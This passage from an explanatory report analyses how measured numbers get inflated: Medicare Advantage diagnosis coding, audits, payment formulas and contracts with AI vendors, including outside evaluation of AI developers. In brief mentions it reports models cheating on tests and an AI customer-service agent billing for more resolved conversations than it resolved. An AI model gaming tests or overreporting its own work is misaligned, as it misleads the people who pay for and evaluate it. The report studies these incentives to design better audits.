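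That argument protects only a plan whose records are at least as accurate as traditional Medicare's. It also counts only false codes, but traditional Medicare leaves out many true diagnoses too, which raises payments to a thorough plan, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people. Adjusting for false codes alone would correct the error that lowers payments to plans but not the one that raises them. CMS first answered the insurers with its own study, which found that errors in traditional Medicare's data did not bias payments to plans. In the final rule, it relied on a legal argument instead.

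In May 2025, while the lawsuit was going on, CMS announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts every year, up from about 60, and sample up to 200 records a year from each plan instead of 35. It planned to increase its coding staff from 40 to about 2,000 and to use software to flag unsupported diagnoses. Without extrapolation, though, the expansion doesn't change a plan's financial incentive much. A plan like the one in the example used to face an audit of 35 records about once in nine years, at an average cost of about $650 a year. It would now lose $34,000 a year, against a gain of $17 million.

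Lawsuits can recover far more. In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente would pay $556 million to settle allegations about their Medicare Advantage diagnoses. The government alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser pressed its doctors to add diagnoses to their notes after visits, sometimes months later, including conditions that patients didn't have or that had played no part in the visit. The settlement did not determine liability. Kaiser said it admitted no wrongdoing and settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of a long case, so the $556 million is not an estimate of how much false coding there was.

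If the allegations are true, a RADV audit would have missed many of these diagnoses, because an addition to the note gives the auditor a record that supports the code. The case came from whistleblowers inside the organisation, the first of whom sued in 2013. Estimates for 2021 and 2022 show Kaiser as one of the most restrained large insurers in its coding. They don't contradict the allegations, since the alleged conduct ended in 2018, but a low average doesn't show that particular diagnoses are right.

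### What has to survive for an audit to work

An auditor of an AI scribe faces the Kaiser problem in a new form, because the software writes the note that supports the code. If the note wrongly lists a patient's diabetes as a problem dealt with at the visit, only a recording would show that the doctor did nothing about it.

The auditor needs to see what was said, what the software drafted and what the clinician changed before signing. For coding AI, the equivalent is a log of every code the software proposed, including those the clinician rejected, along with the software's version and settings. Unlike a signed note and a final list of codes, the log would show whether clinicians accept suggestions that raise the bill more readily than those that don't.

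GAO warned in July 2026 that some of these tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits the checks that health care providers themselves can make. It also warned that few independent studies of accuracy exist, and cited a coding software developer's figure of more than 95 percent accuracy at a group of five hospitals. Without the underlying records, outsiders can't confirm such a figure or find out whether the remaining errors mostly raise the bill.

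A good reason to delete recordings is that a breach would expose everything the patient said, including things no doctor would put in a note. GAO adds that vendors differ in how long they keep data and that patients don't always know they are being recorded. Medicare's audits make the conflict worse because they run so late. When CMS expanded them in 2025, it still hadn't finished auditing 2018 payments, which were based on 2017 visits. Keeping every recording for eight years in case an auditor asks for it would create a large risk for a small benefit.

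A random sample of recordings would be enough to check the notes. Riverside's analysis covered 157,000 visits. If 10 percent of the notes contained an unsupported diagnosis, reviewers who listened to recordings of 1 percent of the visits, or 1,570, would usually estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points. The clinic could keep all the recordings for a month, let an outside body draw the sample after clinicians have signed their notes, and then delete the rest. If clinicians knew in advance which visits were in the sample, they would take more care over those notes.

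If reviewers finished within the month, the clinic could delete the sampled recordings too and keep only the findings. That would protect patients best, but nobody could then check the reviewers, and such checks proved useful in Gujarat, where engineers re-measured pollution. Keeping a few hundred recordings for longer, with the patients' consent and where neither the clinic nor the vendor can reach them, seems worth the added privacy risk. The findings would apply only to patients who agreed to recording, and those who refuse may have more sensitive conditions and different notes.

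### An outside evaluator inside an AI company

An AI developer's records are even harder for outsiders to reach than a clinic's. Developers decide who gets access, and no regulator has the role that CMS has in a RADV audit. The best-known outside evaluator is METR, whose finding that models cheat on tests was discussed earlier. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

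Judged by the Gujarat example, METR has an independent source of pay, but the company it evaluates still chooses whether to invite it back. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its work depends on good relationships with companies. This affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each company could also withdraw partway through without anyone announcing it.

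The terms of outside review at Anthropic changed several times during 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document and subject to a company veto. METR had the deepest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

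| Evaluation | What METR saw | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Their best internal models and non-public data | Redact, or leave silently, but not block publication | METR noted redactions only if they were highly relevant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the edited text |
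| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto | No redactions, minor changes |
| Research acceleration, November | Over eleven weeks inside the company, with internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evaluation with the deepest access had the most evidence redacted, probably because an evaluator who sees only a summary has little confidential information to reveal. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, but the same material would help a reader judge whether METR was right.

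A veto can distort the evidence even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews that come out, just as customers see only the best of 27 model variants. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on it, therefore matters a good deal. METR used that right to publish a table describing in general terms what it had seen but could not discuss.

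METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its published evidence rests largely on a benchmark index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Readers can check this part of the argument but have to trust METR for the rest, and METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

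Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued against that kind of reliance about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement calls on difficult scientific questions. She adds that published evidence lets other scientists tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one. Gujarat's plants knew which auditors were lenient, and an AI company that picks its evaluator may also know which evaluators are lenient.

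### Fixing the analysis in advance

A range from 1.1 to 2.9 lets someone with an interest in the answer choose a result that suits them. A company could pick an analysis near the bottom to look cautious, or one near the top to impress investors, without falsifying anything. Researchers who run medical trials limit this freedom through pre-registration, which means publishing the main question, the data they will use and the method of analysis before seeing the results.

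For an AI evaluation, the plan would name the benchmarks, the baseline period, the models to include and the settings to run them at. Publishing it would also let readers see when results are missing. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Readers know this because METR disclosed it, but with a public plan they would have noticed the gap themselves.

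Pre-registration suits some of this work badly, because evaluators can't specify an analysis before they have thought of it. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that evaluators should be forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them. An evaluator could still fix the method for the headline estimate in advance and label everything else as exploratory.

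### When the low number pays

A developer gains from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score can mean extra safeguards and a later release. An insurer similarly gains from lowering a hospital's bill. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

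The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it gave a yes-or-no answer where the private document gave a near tie. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

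METR (2026) found a different weakness in an earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In a survey about the use of its model, the company had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. The survey was also too small to show much about the overall level of risk. METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have passed the claim despite its inadequate support.

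Testing for a dangerous ability also needs different rules. Counting the best of several attempts makes a model that is for sale look better than it is, but it may be the right measure for a dangerous task. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 5 percent of the time, someone who makes 50 independent attempts and can recognise success has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one. A developer that reported only the 5 percent would be accurate but badly misleading. Running the model at a low effort setting or without its usual tools can also understate the danger, so an evaluator should check whether the developer did either.

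Where secrecy is justified, a second evaluator could read the same unredacted evidence and report separately whether it reached the same conclusion, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. It would help if the company didn't choose this evaluator. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Congress has fewer experts than METR, but its future access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

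## Can payment be designed so that inflating the number does not pay?

Audits recover money after a payer has paid for an inflated number. A payer can also write the payment formula so that inflation earns less. Economists have worked out the limits of this approach, and Medicare has tried several versions on Medicare Advantage plans since 2010. None removes the reward for inflation entirely, and each gives up some accuracy or creates a new incentive.

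### Paying for the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers who earn more for basic skills will probably spend more time on them. Some of that time will come from things that standardised tests measure badly, such as creative thinking and good writing. If we leave risk aside, the best rate of pay for effort on the measured task is

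$$a = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

where $B_1$ is what the payer gains from another unit of effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. The factor $d$ is how much effort leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

Suppose a payer gains $100 from an extra hour that a doctor spends on complete records, and $80 from an extra hour of advice to patients, which nobody can measure. If each extra hour on records takes half an hour from advice, the payer should offer $60 for it, which is $100 minus the $40 of lost advice. If it takes a full hour, the payer should offer $20. If it takes a full hour and the advice is worth $120, the result is −$20, and the payer should not reward record-keeping at all. Better records can also come with better advice, for example when software writes the note and frees the doctor to talk. The payer should then offer more than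 $100.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage beats any bonus when the unmeasured task is essential, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Their result depends on the assumption that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Teachers probably do, and a software vendor that wants its contract renewed might.

They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong incentive pay and another does the rest for a fixed wage. An insurer that employs its own chart reviewers has done something like this. This protects the doctor's time with patients, but the reviewers still have a reason to inflate the count.

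### Why a payer should use a number less than the data suggest

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study that second problem. Let $\eta$ be the value a number would have if nobody's pay depended on it, and $\gamma$ how good a particular clinic or plan is at gaming it. The payer sets a weight $\beta$ on the reported number $x$:

$$\text{payment} = \beta_0 + \beta x, \qquad x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

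Here $m$ is how easy the number is to move, and $\beta_0$ is a fixed amount that keeps the average payment right. Doubling the weight doubles the gaming. The payer wants each payment to be as close as possible to $\eta$.

In the paper's simplest example $m$ is 1, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The average squared error of the payment is then

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

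The first term is the error from paying too little for real differences, and the second is the error from paying for gaming.

| What the payer does | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the number and pays everyone the same | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the weight that fitted before money was involved | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to a lower weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

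A payer that doesn't expect gaming does no better than one that ignores the number. If it notices the problem and re-estimates every year, the weight it puts on the number will go from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settle at 0.68. That weight best fits the data, so lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy. Lowering it also reduces gaming, which makes the number more informative, and the payer does best with a weight of 0.59.

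It is hard to keep the weight there. Once gaming has fallen, an analyst will estimate a weight of 0.74 from new data and reasonably point out that the payer is wasting information. If the payer updates the weight in response, it ends up back at 0.68.

In this example, most of the benefit comes from taking gaming into account, and the commitment adds only a little. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can add much more when those with the lowest true values are the best at gaming.

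The harm comes entirely from differences in plans' ability to game the number. If every plan inflated its number by the same amount, the payer could subtract that amount and lose nothing. In the model, gaming also has no value. A payer that values complete records for their own sake should accept a somewhat higher weight, because part of the response to payment is that records become more complete.

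### V28 lowered the price of the most inflated conditions

CMS prices its condition categories roughly as in the second row of the table. It estimates those prices only from traditional Medicare data, so using newer data doesn't correct for plans' own coding.

V28 moved away from this by setting some prices below their statistical value. MedPAC had found that the fifth of contracts with the most intensive coding recorded angina, a type of chest pain, 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did. CMS dropped angina from the model. Plans also recorded diabetes with complications unusually often, so CMS gave all three levels of diabetes the same price. A plan now gains nothing by moving a member from uncomplicated to complicated diabetes.

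V28 halved coding intensity for 2024, a cut of 8.8 percentage points. An earlier revision, phased in between 2014 and 2016, cut it by only about 2.5 points. The V28 cut was also well targeted. Insurers that had coded more than 25 percent above traditional Medicare lost 23 points on average, those 20 to 25 percent above it lost 11.5, and those below it lost less than 2.

The targeting was still rough. Three insurers had almost identical coding intensity under the old model, between 14.5 and 14.9 percent. Under V28, it was 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent. Plans that had specialised in diagnoses CMS left alone kept most of their advantage.

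In the first two years of V28, insurers passed on to members only 17 to 24 percent of the expected loss from payment cuts, by reducing benefits or raising members' costs, according to an analysis that KFF cites. They had passed on about half after earlier payment changes, and had warned that members would lose benefits if payments were cut.

### A lower price rewards avoiding sick people

Some patients with diabetes really have complications and cost more to treat, and V28 no longer pays more for them. The earlier group of 1,000 people illustrates the general problem. In that group, 800 people cost $10,000 each, and 200 have a condition that raises their cost to $15,000. An accurate formula pays $10,000 for everyone and another $5,000 for the condition. Suppose the payer halves the payment for the condition to $2,500 to discourage false diagnoses, and raises the basic amount to $10,500 to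 keep the total at $11 million.

A false diagnosis now earns half as much. But a plan makes $500 on every healthy member and loses $2,000 on every sick one. If it lowers the share of its members who have the condition from 20 percent to 10, it gains $250 per member without recording anything false. It could do this without refusing to enroll anyone, for example by leaving the specialists those patients need out of its network.

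Nobody in Frankel and Kartik's model chooses whom to enrol, so it leaves out the risk that plans will avoid sick members. Medicare should therefore probably cut its prices less than the model suggests. One measure KFF lists, two-sided reinsurance, would help. Medicare would pay plans extra for members with extremely high, unexpected costs, and plans would pay in when members cost far less than predicted. This would make sick members less risky to enrol, but it would also reduce a plan's reward for saving money.

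### The 2027 rule on chart reviews

A payer can also stop counting diagnoses from a source that is easy to inflate. Starting in 2027, CMS will exclude diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, which are not tied to a record of a specific visit, except for members who have moved from another insurer. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) reports that plans submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023, and about 85 percent of them matched no visit with the same patient and billing provider within three days.

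CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a fact sheet, puts the saving at 1.53 percent of payments. CMS also expects underlying trends to raise plans' risk scores by 2.5 percent in the same year, which would more than cancel the saving.

Most commenters opposed the proposal. They argued that technical problems prevent plans from linking some true diagnoses, that smaller and regional plans would suffer most, and that a chronic illness may not lead to a claim every year. CMS replied that plans must report every service on a visit record, whether or not anyone paid a claim for it, so a true diagnosis can still count. That answers the objection for care that took place, but not for a chronic illness that nobody dealt with that year, though such a patient probably costs less than the price allows for.

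A more serious doubt is that the rule may not change much, because linked reviews add most of the diagnoses and will still count. KFF also says insurers may put more effort into linking the rest. It notes that V28 had already narrowed the vascular disease category, one of the conditions that unlinked reviews most often added.

Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, makes the same point more strongly in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*. He thinks the rule could do more harm than good, because insurers would spend money recovering the lost diagnoses and pass on some of the cost. In the full letter (Brookings, 2026), he notes that fewer than 0.1 percent of members had an unlinked review and no visit that year. Some insurers already link nearly all their reviews.

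This is compatible with the 85 percent that CMS couldn't match. CMS looked for a visit to the same provider at about the same time, while Fiedler's figure covers any visit in the year. By his figure, most of these members saw someone, but a plan can link a review only to the visit that the chart describes, and the record of that visit may still be missing. If it is, the plan can still ask a doctor to record the diagnosis at the next appointment.

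CMS had also proposed to re-estimate its prices from newer data, which would have lowered payments more than the chart-review rule. It dropped the idea for 2027 to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, but HFMA reports that the new estimates could return in 2028 or later. The proposal had drawn a record of nearly 47,000 comments, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. The overall payment increase went from 0.09 percent in January to 2.48 percent in April, and Patil and Schmidt, writing for Georgetown University, say that CMS often revises its proposals upward. CMS therefore faces pressure from the companies it pays, in addition to the temptation in Frankel and Kartik's model, where the payer wants to abandon its commitment because of its own data.

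Dropping the new estimates leaves a larger excess. Fiedler calculated that the January proposals would reduce MedPAC's 4 percent excess by 2.4 points, leaving about 1.6 percent, or about 3 percent if insurers recaptured every excluded diagnosis. The same calculation with the final figures gives a reduction of only 0.15 points, so the excess would stay at almost 4 percent if the chart-review rule works perfectly and rise to about 5.4 percent if insurers recapture every excluded diagnosis.

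### Flat cuts, tiered cuts and two years of diagnoses

A larger cut to every plan's scores could close the remaining gap. Suppose three plans of equal size have equally healthy members who cost $10,000 each. One codes as traditional Medicare does, one codes 10 percent higher and one 20 percent higher.

| Plan's coding | No cut | Flat cut of 9.1 percent | Tiered cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as traditional Medicare | $10,000 | $9,091 | $10,000 |
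| 10 percent higher | $11,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 percent higher | $12,000 | $10,909 | $10,000 |

The flat cut gets the total right, but it takes $909 per member from the honest plan and leaves the heaviest coder $909 ahead. It also barely changes the incentive, since each new diagnosis still brings in about 91 percent of its old price. Fiedler agrees that a cut suited to each plan would be better, but argues that this is hard to do and that refusing to raise the flat cut only makes payments less accurate on average. He is right about the average, but the honest plan in the table would have to offer fewer benefits to cover its loss, and could lose members to the heaviest coder.

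A tiered cut takes more from plans that have coded more. MedPAC has described a version with high, medium and low tiers, each with a cut based on its average coding intensity. This works perfectly in the table because we know all the members are equally healthy. If the third plan's members really were 20 percent sicker, they would cost $12,000 each and the tiered cut would leave the plan $2,000 short per member. Estimates of coding intensity based on age, sex and Medicaid status are more reliable for the whole programme than for one plan, especially a plan that specialises in sick people. Tiers also give a plan a reason to code up to the edge of its tier and stop there.

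MedPAC would first remove the causes of the gap that it can identify, then cut scores to offset whatever remains. Since 2016 it has recommended ignoring diagnoses that appear only on health risk assessments and using two years of diagnoses instead of one. Ignoring chart reviews would fit the same approach. A plan could still use a home visit to find an untreated illness, but it would earn nothing for the diagnosis, even a correct one, until treatment began.

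Using two years of diagnoses makes traditional Medicare's records more complete. In the group of 1,000, traditional Medicare's doctors recorded 60 percent of true cases, and a plan that recorded all of them received 3.3 percent too much. If each case has a 60 percent chance of entering the record in any year, two years capture 84 percent, and the overpayment falls to 1.4 percent. The real improvement would be smaller, because a doctor who leaves out a diagnosis one year will often leave it out the next. A false diagnosis would also count for two years instead of one.

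### Contracts with AI vendors

A hospital or clinic that buys AI faces the same choices on a smaller scale. The simplest is a flat fee, which suits a product whose value is mostly hard to measure. An AI scribe's notes should be accurate and readable as well as complete, and a fee per recorded diagnosis would reward only completeness. But with a flat fee, the vendor loses its incentive to improve the software, and the buyer pays in full even if it fails. The incentive to inflate may also return at renewal, if the vendor knows the clinic will judge it by the number of diagnoses. A flat fee to the vendor also doesn't change what an insurer pays the clinic, so a clinic that earns more for each diagnosis will still prefer the software that finds the most.

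A buyer can also combine a fixed fee with a smaller payment for results, much as ACCESS caps the reduction for missed targets at half. Frankel and Kartik's argument for a low weight applies only if the vendor responds to that buyer's contract. A vendor with thousands of customers designs its product for all of them, so one small clinic that lowers its rate will not get a more accurate number. The clinic would do better to pay what each reported result is worth on average. Large payers, or buyers that negotiate together, have more to gain from committing to a lower weight.

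Another option is to pay on a measure that the vendor can't alter. The earlier customer-service agent billed for 700 resolved conversations when only 500 customers had received help. The buyer could contact 100 of the 400 customers who left silently and pay for the share who say they got an answer. That would estimate the number of real resolutions to within about 34, or about $34 on a bill of $495. But the calls could easily cost more than the $198 in dispute. The method suits large contracts better, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of conversations.

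KFF lists prescription claims, clinical data from health records and member surveys as other possible evidence of how sick Medicare enrollees are. Health records would be less useful where an AI scribe helps write them. These measures can be noisy, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula lowers the rate of pay for noisy measures because a vendor wants compensation for carrying the risk.

A buyer can instead keep a separate measure only for audits. For example, it could track how many customers telephone within a week of a "resolved" chat and compare that with the vendor's resolution rate. If the buyer deducts money for each call, the vendor has a reason to make the telephone number harder to find. So the buyer has to leave this useful information out of the payment formula and use it only to decide when to investigate.

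The last option is to reset the price after the AI is in use. In the invented kidney clinic example, the payer offered $1,000 per recorded case when the clinic recorded 120 cases. With the AI the clinic records 190, so a price of $632 would bring the total back to about $120,000. This controls spending, but a clinic of the same size without the AI would now receive about $76,000 for care that used to earn it $120,000. Clinics would also still gain by inflating their counts. Where a payer sets one price for hundreds of clinics, one clinic's false records hardly affect that price, and each false record still earns the clinic $632.
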